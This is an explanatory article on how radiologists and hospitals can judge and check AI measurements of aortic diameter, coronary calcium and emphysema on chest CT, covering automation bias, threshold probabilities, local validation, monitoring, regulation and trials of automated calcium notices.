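Emergency physicians may need a second reader most. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) used a simulation to test whether an AI alert would catch collapsed lungs that these physicians had missed on X-rays. Its subtitle describes the effect on CT use as "redirecting rather than reducing", so a second reader may change which patients get CT without reducing the number of scans.

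Measuring every aorta by hand first would also lose the time the software saves. A quicker option is to commit to a rough judgement first, such as where the descending aorta looks widest. This takes seconds and is aimed at the kind of error that misled both radiologists in Tokyo, although thick clot can be hard to recognise without contrast. This approach still needs testing. Showing the software's planes but hiding its diameter would keep most of the time saving, but it would not have prevented the Tokyo error, because the plane was in the wrong place.

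### What readers say and what they do

Hospitals often ask staff whether they trust a new tool or find it useful, but the answers can differ from what staff do with it. In Müller's study, the resident reported a better overview in 18 of 20 cases with the AI tool, although reading took 67 seconds longer on average.

The 220 American physicians showed a similar gap. Some saw a box around the suspicious area of the X-ray, while others saw a typical example of the disease. Those who saw boxes accepted the advice more readily and after less thought, whether it was right or wrong. Yet they did not rate the advice as clearly more useful and were no more confident in their diagnoses. The boxes improved accuracy when the advice was correct and made no clear difference when it was wrong.

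The coloured outline on a CT scan is a similar kind of explanation. A neat line across the aorta may make a wrong diameter look convincing, so the outline helps only if the reader checks it against the vessel wall.

According to RSNA, Dratsch has also suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment did not test these remedies. Radiologists rely more appropriately on a large language model's advice when it includes step-by-step reasoning than when it lists possible diagnoses. The list makes them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

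Recording how often readers accept correct output and how often they accept wrong output tests their trust better than a survey does. A reader who accepts 95% of correct diameters and 90% of wrong ones is hardly checking, while one who accepts 95% of correct diameters but only 20% of wrong ones is relying on the software sensibly, even if both would give the same answer in a survey.

### From finding disease to measuring it

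The mammography results probably apply most directly to nodules, because the software has to find a nodule before it can measure it. A missed nodule leaves the slice unmarked, like a missed cancer on a mammogram. A falsely normal aortic diameter may affect the reader in the same way. False alarms should be less harmful if someone checks them, but checking takes time.

The high error rates in the mammography experiments are more realistic for measurement software than they seem. Dratsch's system was wrong in 30% of the main test cases, and the radiologists in Rueckel's study corrected about a third of the software's aortic diameters, though many of those corrections were probably small.

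An aortic diameter can be slightly wrong, unlike cancer detection, where the software either marks a cancer or misses it. A reader can't reliably correct a 1 mm error and usually doesn't need to, unless the diameter is close to a threshold for surgery. Averaging the reader's and the software's measurements works well for errors of that size but badly for large ones. In the simple model, giving the software's measurement a weight of 0.3 when it is wrong by 14 mm would still leave the final diameter about 4 mm off. The reader needs to reject a measurement with such a large error altogether, but can do so only if they recognise the error.

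How well a reader can correct an error also depends on the measurement. Readers can redraw an aortic diameter in about a minute. They can roughly subtract the calcium on a heart valve, as in the case of the smoker with the cough, or remeasure a nodule's diameter, although its volume is harder to correct by hand. Nobody can count the dark voxels in a lung by eye, so a reader who doubts an LAV% can only reject it and grade the emphysema visually. The readers in Tokyo remeasured every aorta themselves, so their good average results don't show how well readers would handle a number they can only accept or reject.

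## Deciding how far to rely on a result

Radiologists in several of the experiments could not tell which outputs to trust. Calibrated reliance means weighting each result by how accurate the software is in that kind of case, so a clinician may accept its diameter measurement for one patient and reject it for the next. To do this, clinicians need a short routine to follow for each result, and their hospital needs to have tested the software on its own scans.

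### A routine for one result

Once the scan has passed the checks on series, kernel, contrast and coverage, four steps remain:

1. Look at the overlay on the original slices. If the outline follows the wrong structure, the number is useless however plausible it looks.
2. Ask whether this patient has a known cause of failure, such as earlier aortic surgery, a coronary stent or scarred lungs.
3. Compare the number with the nearest threshold at which the patient's care would change.
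4. Accept the number, re-measure, or order a dedicated scan.

Checking the overlay comes first because the comparison with a threshold uses average accuracy figures, which apply only when the outline is roughly right. After that check, many results need no further work. For example, if the outline is clean and the mid-ascending aorta measures 34 mm, an error of 3 mm in either direction would make no difference.

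Re-measuring helps when the software has misread a clear image. If heart motion has made the wall of the aortic root appear double, the patient needs a gated scan instead.

### An aorta of 53 mm

Suppose the software reports a diameter of 53 mm for the middle of the ascending aorta in a 70-year-old woman who has no symptoms and has never had aortic surgery. The software's outline fits the aortic wall. The main threshold for surgery is 55 mm, so her doctor needs to know how likely it is that the true diameter is already at least 55 mm.

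If the software's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and no bias, the chance is

$$P(\text{true} \geq T) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T - m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $m$ is the measured diameter, $T$ is the threshold and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With a $\sigma$ of 2 mm, the threshold is one standard deviation above her measurement, and the chance is about 16%. For a measured 45 mm it is five standard deviations away, and the chance is less than one in a million.

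| Measured diameter | Chance of 55 mm or more, $\sigma$ = 2 mm | Chance of 55 mm or more, $\sigma$ = 4 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 45 mm | Almost none | 0.6% |
| 50 mm | 0.6% | 11% |
| 53 mm | 16% | 31% |
| 55 mm | 50% | 50% |
| 57 mm | 84% | 69% |

The 2 mm column fits Hamelink's results in mostly ordinary aortas, while the 4 mm column is closer to what Monti and Fink found in diseased or repaired ones.

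The formula makes three assumptions that can fail, one of which is that the measurements are unbiased. If the software measures 2 mm too wide on scans without contrast, the best estimate of her diameter is 51 mm and the chance falls to about 2%.

The formula also treats all true diameters around 53 mm as equally likely before the measurement, although 51 mm is more common than 55 mm in most groups of patients. If diameters in patients like her average 42 mm with a standard deviation of 6 mm, the chance falls from 16% to about 5%.

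The third assumption, that errors follow a bell curve, matters most for reassuring results. A bell curve with a $\sigma$ of 2 mm practically rules out an error of 10 mm, yet the software in Tokyo led two radiologists to make an error of 14 mm. Suppose 1% of readings of 45 mm come from gross failures, and 1 in 20 of those patients actually has an aorta of 55 mm or more. The chance that a reading of 45 mm hides an aorta that large through such a failure is then about 1 in 2,000. That is still small, but more than a thousand times what the formula gives, and only checking the images can reduce it.

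For the woman whose aorta measured 53 mm, the next step is for a radiologist to re-measure it by hand. If the radiologist also gets 53 mm, and the typical error is 1.3 mm, the chance that the true diameter is 55 mm or more is about 6%, as long as the two measurements don't share a mistake. She would still need a gated scan, because an experienced team might already operate at 53 mm and should not plan surgery from an ordinary chest CT.

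A patient whose aorta measures 45 mm is far from needing surgery but is at the size where the Basel team would start follow-up. The true diameter is about equally likely to be above or below that threshold. A mistake there would only lead to one unnecessary scan or a late one, so a quick re-measurement is enough.

### A calcium volume of 87 mm³

The 66-year-old smoker with the cough has no stent, and his first scan showed a calcium volume of 87 mm³ after the reader excluded the deposit on the mitral valve. The nearest cut-off in the Siemens default set is 100 mm³, where mild calcium becomes moderate and the guideline recommends a stronger statin.

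Calcium errors grow with the amount of calcium, so the calculation works better with ratios than with differences. In ImaLife, the median difference between two scans was 28.5% of their average. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.30 for one measurement, and

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(100/87)}{0.30}\right) \approx 32\%$$

There is therefore roughly a one-in-three chance that the average of many repeat scans would put him in the higher category. The figure is approximate because the ImaLife data contained more large differences than a bell curve would produce.

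A more precise calcium volume would not settle the patient's treatment, because the cut-off is uncertain. Van Assen's team placed the same cut-off at 250 mm³. The radiologist can grade the calcium by eye, which the guideline accepts, and the patient's doctor can consider that grade alongside his cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking. If the choice of statin dose still depends on the amount of calcium, a gated scan would give a proper Agatston score.

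If the software had reported 900 mm³ of calcium, clearly in the coronary arteries, the doctor could have accepted the result at once. The true volume might have been 700 or 1,200 mm³, but the treatment would have been the same.

### An emphysema percentage of 14

A 61-year-old man has an LAV% of 14 on a low-dose screening scan, and the default second band starts at 12.5%. The repeatability coefficient of 4.5 points from NELSON corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 1.6 points. With that $\sigma$, the formula gives an 18% chance that he belongs in the lowest band.

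That 18% is misleading because it covers only the random variation between similar scans. A low dose or a hard kernel raises LAV% in nearly everyone, possibly by more than the 1.5 points that separate the patient from the cut-off. For emphysema, the overlay and the original slices therefore matter much more than the distance from a threshold. If the marked voxels are scattered speckle, the radiologist should discard the 14%. If they fill holes without walls in the upper lobes, the patient has emphysema, whatever the exact percentage.

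The hospital can re-measure LAV% by running the software on a soft-kernel series from the same examination. A dedicated scan is rarely worthwhile, because doctors treat COPD according to symptoms, flare-ups and breathing tests rather than a fixed LAV%. It can be worthwhile when a specialist is planning a procedure to reduce lung volume. For this man, visible emphysema is enough reason to arrange spirometry and, if he still smokes, to help him stop.

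### Testing the software on local scans

To judge a single result, clinicians need to know how often the software fails, and a published failure rate may not apply at their hospital. In *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI*, Fornell quotes Christoph Wald, chair of the college's informatics commission, as saying that AI does not necessarily work in a hospital as it did in pre-market testing.

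In 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first guidance on the subject, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. It advises hospitals to test each tool on their own data before relying on it. The test scans should come from different scanner makers, models and protocols, range from good to poor quality, and include very low-dose images where the hospital uses them. The hospital should decide what results are acceptable before it sees any. It can run the test on a system separate from patient care, or with a few users first.

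For these measurements, a reasonable test would take consecutive scans and count each of the following as a failure:

- the software received the wrong series, or rejected a scan that met its requirements
- the outline followed the wrong structure
- the aortic diameter differed from a radiologist's by more than 5 mm
- the error moved the patient across a treatment threshold.

The radiologist should measure before seeing the software's result, for the reasons that made the Portuguese panel's figures hard to interpret.

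A test without failures is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ scans is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean test is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Scans tested, no failures | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A hospital that does 10,000 chest CTs a year could pass a test of 150 scans and still get 200 wrong results a year. If the 150 scans are split evenly among five scanners, each contributes only 30, and one scanner could have a failure rate of nearly 10% without anyone noticing.

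Consecutive scans also contain too few dilated aortas to show how many the software misses. If its sensitivity were 77%, as found in Bath, and 2.5% of patients had a dilated aorta, 150 scans that the software reports as normal would contain about one missed dilatation. The hospital can estimate sensitivity more precisely by adding 50 scans on which radiologists have already measured a dilated aorta. The estimate would then be accurate to within about 12 percentage points, enough to distinguish 77% from 99%.

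### Monitoring after scanner and software changes

A hospital's accuracy figures become outdated over time. The American College of Radiology recommends regular reports on accuracy, on whether the right scans reach the software and on drift, the gradual loss of performance as scanners, protocols or patients change. It also recommends that hospitals retrain users after each new version, log when readers accept, reject or override a result, and decide in advance who may switch a tool off.

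To check software updates, the hospital can keep about 100 archived scans with agreed measurements and run each new version on them. This would have revealed the 2 mm shift that looked like growth in the smoker's aorta. The archived scans can't show how the software performs on a new scanner, because they all come from the old ones, so the hospital has to repeat the local test on scans from the new machine.

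Between tests, monthly counts can reveal a problem without anyone reading extra scans. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans a month and the software normally flags a wide aorta in 29 of them. In most months, the count would vary by chance between about 19 and 39. If it jumps to 55 in the month after a protocol change, someone should look at the newly flagged scans. The share of rejected scans and the median LAV% are equally easy to track. None of these measures would reveal a fault that affects only a few patients.

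An override log may not show how carefully readers checked the software. In the American study of lung clots, readers agreed with the software equally often whether they bypassed it or checked it closely. A log is therefore more useful if it also includes a sample of accepted results, remeasured by a second reader who has not seen the software's number.

The American College of Radiology also runs a registry, Assess-AI, which lets hospitals compare their AI tools' performance with other sites'. The college says a language model extracts findings from the radiology reports, and the registry checks whether the tool's output agrees with those findings. The uses it supports include lung clots, brain haemorrhage and collapsed lungs, but not aortic size, coronary calcium or emphysema.

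Adding these measurements to a registry would not be simple. In Yacoub's study, the original reports mentioned only 7 of 27 dilated aortas, so a registry would have counted most of the software's correct findings as disagreements. If radiologists instead copy the software's diameter into the report, the software and the report will agree even when the diameter is wrong.

### Planned updates and the rules on oversight

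In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes which changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and how they could affect safety. The company can then release changes that stay within the plan without applying again. If it has no plan, it needs a new clearance only for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Either way, a hospital can receive a new version that the FDA has not reviewed individually.

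This matters most for cloud software, which the company can update without the hospital installing anything. The American College of Radiology asks manufacturers to tell customers before a new version goes live. It asks hospitals to record the version they are running and the scope of any authorised plan. A purchase contract could also give the hospital time to run its archived scans on the new version first.

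In the European Union, the AI Act will add human oversight duties. Manufacturers will have to design high-risk systems so that users can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. These duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028.

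If a company has lawfully sold a software model before that date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Hospitals, however, must already take steps to help their staff understand the AI they use, although the law doesn't specify how well staff must understand it.

The rules could still change. The European Commission had proposed exempting medical devices from most of the AI Act, but Parliament and the member states rejected that in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. A separate reform of medical device law is still under discussion. Taylor Wessing writes that the Commission's proposal for that reform would make device law the main framework for medical AI. Parliament's health committee was scheduled to vote on the reform on 3 December 2026. That day the TÜV-Verband, which represents German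 testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. Its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is reasonable for software whose errors are hard to see in a table.

### What follows a flagged finding

A correct measurement helps a patient only if someone acts on it. The NOTIFY-1 trial at Stanford tested this with coronary calcium on chest scans from 2014 to 2019. An algorithm found calcium in 424 of 2,113 patients who had no known artery disease and no statin prescription. After further exclusions left 194 patients, a radiologist confirmed the calcium in 173, and the trial compared only those. About half of the 173, along with their primary care doctors, received a notice with a picture of the calcium and the guideline's advice on statins. The rest received usual care.

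| Within six months | Notified (86 patients) | Usual care (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Statin prescribed | 44 (51.2%) | 6 (6.9%) |
| Tested for coronary disease | 13 (15.1%) | 2 (2.3%) |

The notice greatly increased statin prescribing. It also led to about one extra patient being tested for every three or four extra statin prescriptions. The trial was too small and short to show whether the statins prevented heart attacks or whether the tests found anything useful.

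The AI INFORM trial at Mass General Brigham, presented in July 2026, sent notices only to doctors. It randomised 660 patients whose scans showed calcium. After a year, 63% of patients whose doctors were notified had started or stepped up cholesterol treatment, compared with 19% under usual care. LDL cholesterol fell by an average of 17 mg/dL in the notified group and 4 mg/dL under usual care. About 17% of each group had heart imaging. The extra tests in NOTIFY-1 may therefore have come from telling patients directly, though the two trials also differed in their hospitals and patients.

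Nine patients died in the notified group, four of them from cardiovascular causes, and two died in the other group, one from a cardiovascular cause. These numbers are small and chance is a likely explanation, but researchers running larger trials should watch for the same pattern. Nanox.AI, whose software found the calcium, helped fund the trial.

A trial large enough to measure an effect on heart attacks is planned. BiotechHunter's *NOTIFY (New Observations Taking Information From Yesterday)* lists a target of 40,000 participants and a completion date of June 2032. Until then, the case for sending notices rests on evidence of better prescribing and lower cholesterol.

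Some hospitals already act on automated results. Stamford Health in Connecticut has used Bunkerhill Health's coronary calcium tool since 2024 and has added one for calcium in the aortic valve, which can stiffen and narrow the valve. Hodson (2026) reports that both tools automatically notify the ordering physician when a score is high and recommend a referral to cardiology. The cardiologist then takes a history and may send patients with symptoms for a contrast scan of the coronary arteries or a stress test, or straight to catheterisation if the concern is serious enough.

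Stamford tried the valve tool on about 300 patients who had chest CT for other reasons. Eleven had severe valve calcium and a narrowed valve confirmed by ultrasound. About a third of the group had valve calcium but had never had the ultrasound. These findings are useful because a severely narrowed valve can be fatal but is treatable. However, the results come from an internal presentation, have no comparison group, and don't show how many patients had unnecessary tests.

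An unneeded repeat CT exposes the patient to more radiation, and an unneeded catheterisation carries a small risk of bleeding or damage to an artery. Patients may worry for months about an aneurysm they don't have, and each unneeded referral takes an appointment from someone else. In the Seoul trial, nodule software doubled the share of people sent for another scan without leading to any lung cancer diagnoses.

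### Sending results before a radiologist has checked them

The main argument for sending results straight to the treating doctor is that many findings are otherwise never acted on. Fierce Healthcare reports that software at the University of Texas Medical Branch found significant, unaddressed coronary calcium in 11.7% of patients having routine chest CT. The argument is stronger for old scans, because a hospital may have years of them archived and no radiologist with time to reread them. Coronary calcium is usually treated with a cheap, well-understood drug, and the doctor who receives the result will talk to the patient before prescribing it.

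Payment may also encourage hospitals to run AI calcium analysis widely, whether or not they have staff to check the results. Pennic (2026) reports in *CMS Establishes New Billing Code for AI-Driven Calcium Analysis on CT Scans* that Medicare introduced a payment route in April 2026 for AI analysis of coronary and valve calcium on chest CT.

One reason to check results is that some users may not recognise an error. The American College of Radiology recommends that only physicians who could do the same work without the AI use its output. It also advises against passing on or permanently storing results that such a physician has not incorporated into the report. The intended users of AI-Rad Companion's aortic module include emergency physicians and general practitioners, many of whom would not meet the College's standard for using the output.

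The trial evidence also favours having a radiologist check the algorithm's result. In NOTIFY-1, the radiologist did not confirm calcium in 21 of the 194 patients, so about one notice in nine would have been wrong without this check. The follow-up trial kept the check, according to Stanford Health Care's *Picture of Incidental Calcium To Understand Risk Estimate (PICTURE) Trial*. Stanford's results therefore support radiologist-confirmed notices, not automatic ones. Ron Blankstein, an investigator in AI INFORM, told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that someone still has to check what the algorithm marked as calcium, although agreement was high in most cases.

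Checking only the scans that the software flags takes little time. In 10,000 scans a year, 250 of them with a dilated aorta, software as accurate as it was in Bath would raise about 190 true alarms and 100 false ones. At two minutes each, a radiologist could review all 290 in about ten hours a year and spare about 100 patients a false notice. Checking calcium results takes longer because calcium is common. If the software flags 20% of scans, as in NOTIFY-1, spending one minute on each flagged scan would take about 33 hours a year and prevent roughly 200 wrong notices.

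Waiting a day or two for this check would rarely do harm, because a wide aorta without symptoms, coronary calcium, emphysema and most nodules can wait that long. So a hospital should have a radiologist confirm each alarm before the notice goes out. For archived scans, the hospital can start with the highest calcium scores, where treatment matters most and a false alarm is least likely.

Reviewing alarms does not help the patients whom the software misses, who are almost 60 of the 250 with a dilated aorta in this example. Finding them would mean also checking the other 9,700 scans, which would take more than 300 hours at the same pace. Their main protection is still the radiologist's ordinary reading of the scan, so a hospital should not let a normal result from the software replace it.
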